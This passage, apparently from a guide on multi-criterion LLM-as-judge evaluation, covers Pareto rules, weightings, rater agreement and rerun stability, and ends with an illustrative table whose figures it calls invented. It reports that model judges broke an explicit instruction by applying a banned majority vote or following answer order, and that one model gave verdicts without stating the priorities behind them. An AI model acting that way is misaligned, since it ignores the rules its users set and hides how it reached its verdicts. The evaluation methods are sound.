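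If the rubric allows any positive weights, A wins only when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This is the *strict Pareto rule*, which picks no winner when A is better on some criteria and worse on others.

To get a winner in such cases, someone has to add a priority. Suppose the campus rubric's author decides that the first two criteria should together carry at least 60% of the weight. A's smallest possible lead is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so A wins. The evaluator should record this decision next to the verdict, because the original rubric alone didn't justify the verdict.

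The same test works for readings if you weight each reading by the share of users who hold it. Suppose one post is plain and another has mnemonics written in difficult words. If a survey puts the share of users who mean simple language between 60% and 80%, the plain post wins throughout that range. If the range is 40% to 80%, either post could win.

### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues tested whether model judges leave such conflicts undecided. They generated short tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger, and compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. The judges saw only which answer had won each criterion and a statement of the strict Pareto rule, which forbade weights, priorities and majority votes.

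Six open-weight models, running without a reasoning mode, made no mistakes when one answer was better on some criteria and worse on none, or when the two were equal. But in 1,345 conflicts, where each answer was better on some criteria, they picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed with the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B, which picked winners most often, chose whichever answer came first in both orders for 766 pairs. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and all of them went to the answer that won more criteria, so the models in effect applied the majority vote that the prompt banned.

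Models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on such bare lists of results. But they didn't always leave conflicts open when they had to read the answers themselves. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, read 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the prompt didn't explain how to handle trade-offs, it picked one in 176 of 400 judgments. In 119 of those, it didn't state the priority behind its choice, so a user wouldn't learn that the verdict depended on someone's priorities.

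Even the explicit rule didn't prevent this on more realistic text. The researchers took 23 pairs of responses from MultiPref for which all four raters agreed that one response was better on one criterion and the other was better on another. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments, and three open-weight reasoning models did so more often. None of these verdicts broke the rule, because the judges had scored the criteria differently from the raters and their own scores didn't conflict. A clearer rule for combining scores can't fix that, so the judge's scores on each criterion need to be checked against people's.

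It is safer to have the judge score the criteria and let code combine the results. Code won't apply a majority rule that no one specified, and the evaluator can rerun it when the author changes her priorities.

### What extra priorities cost

An evaluator who sets priorities among the criteria gets more verdicts, but people are more likely to disagree with the additional ones. Pan and colleagues measured this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI responses on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Limiting each criterion's weight to between 20% and 40% raised this to 80.5%. Under these limits, a response that wins three criteria and loses one wins overall, because the three criteria carry at least 60% of the weight and the fourth carries at most 40%.

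Among comparisons where people had a clear preference, they disagreed with 3.9% of the newly decided verdicts and 0.9% of the original ones. Both rates are low, but they differ enough that the evaluator should report the two groups separately.

Some weightings can keep one criterion from being outvoted by the others. Pan and colleagues also tried weights that let the trust, ethics and safety criterion count for up to 55%. A response that loses only on that criterion could then trail by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so winning on the other three is no longer enough to decide the comparison in its favor. With these weights, the method decided slightly fewer comparisons and made 14 fewer errors.

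If an author can't put her priorities into numbers, the evaluator can show her a few conflicting pairs and rule out any weights that contradict her choices. Pan and colleagues simulated this with existing ratings from MultiPref, using up to four comparisons per person. For two of the 80 people, no set of weights fitted all their choices. For the others, 16 of the 106 extra verdicts contradicted the person's stated preference, a much higher error rate than that of the strict Pareto rule. A handful of comparisons is apparently not enough to learn someone's priorities.

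### Whose scores go into the calculation

A correct calculation can still give a verdict that a particular person would reject. MultiPref's raters scored each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the strict Pareto rule to each rater's own scores, and separately to the average scores of the three other people who rated the same pair. They compared both verdicts with the rater's overall preference.

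On the 2,707 comparisons that both versions decided, disagreement rose from 0.6% with the rater's own scores to 28.8% with the others' scores. Using the scores of just one other person had almost the same effect, so averaging wasn't the cause. The 0.6% may be unusually low, since people who have just scored the criteria will probably try to keep their overall preference consistent with those scores. Still, 28.8% is a high disagreement rate for a rule that makes no mistakes with the scores it gets.

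A score from a panel of raters therefore reflects that panel's judgments. It is suitable for choosing a model for a large group of similar users, but the blogger who wants finance posts should score a few herself before relying on it.

### A results table

A single combined score hides most of these choices, so the evaluator should also publish the results for each criterion, how well the judge agrees with people, and how well people agree with each other. For EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.628 between their judge and each of two annotators, and a kappa of 0.642 between the annotators. These figures are comparable because both measure agreement between two individual scorers.

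The table should also show how often the judge's verdicts change on a rerun, because a stable total can hide many changes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the run without changing anything. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out.

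These verdicts were much less stable than the yes-or-no verdicts in Shergadwala's experiment, probably because many comparisons were close. The outcome changed 43.4% of the time when the judge had called a tie, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. A team that only wants to know which of two models is better may be able to ignore such changes, but a team that uses each verdict as a training label can't.

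The table below shows the first model's results. The agreement figures are invented. In practice, they would come from a separate set of about 100 posts that several people had rated.

| Criterion | Type | Reading | Posts that pass | Kappa between raters | Kappa between judge and raters | Verdicts changed on rerun | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there three takeaways? | Objective | Only one | 10 of 10 | Checked by code | Checked by code | 0% | 20% |
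| Does each give actionable advice? | Subjective | Only one | 9 of 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 4% | 49% |
| Is each easy to remember? | Subjective | Simple language (the author's choice) | 9 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 6% | 31% |
| | | Mnemonic device | 4 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 3% | Not in the score |

The mnemonic row shows why the agreement columns are useful. People agree with each other about mnemonics much more than the judge agrees with them, and the low rate of changed verdicts doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Someone should check those ten posts by hand before relying on the 4 out of 10.

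Below the table, the evaluator should state that three posts meet both readings and all ten meet at least one. She should give the combined score, 92% on the author's reading and between 73% and 95% under the other rules, and name the person who chose the weights. She should also report that eight of the ten posts meet every criterion on the author's reading, since the author will have to edit or discard the other two.
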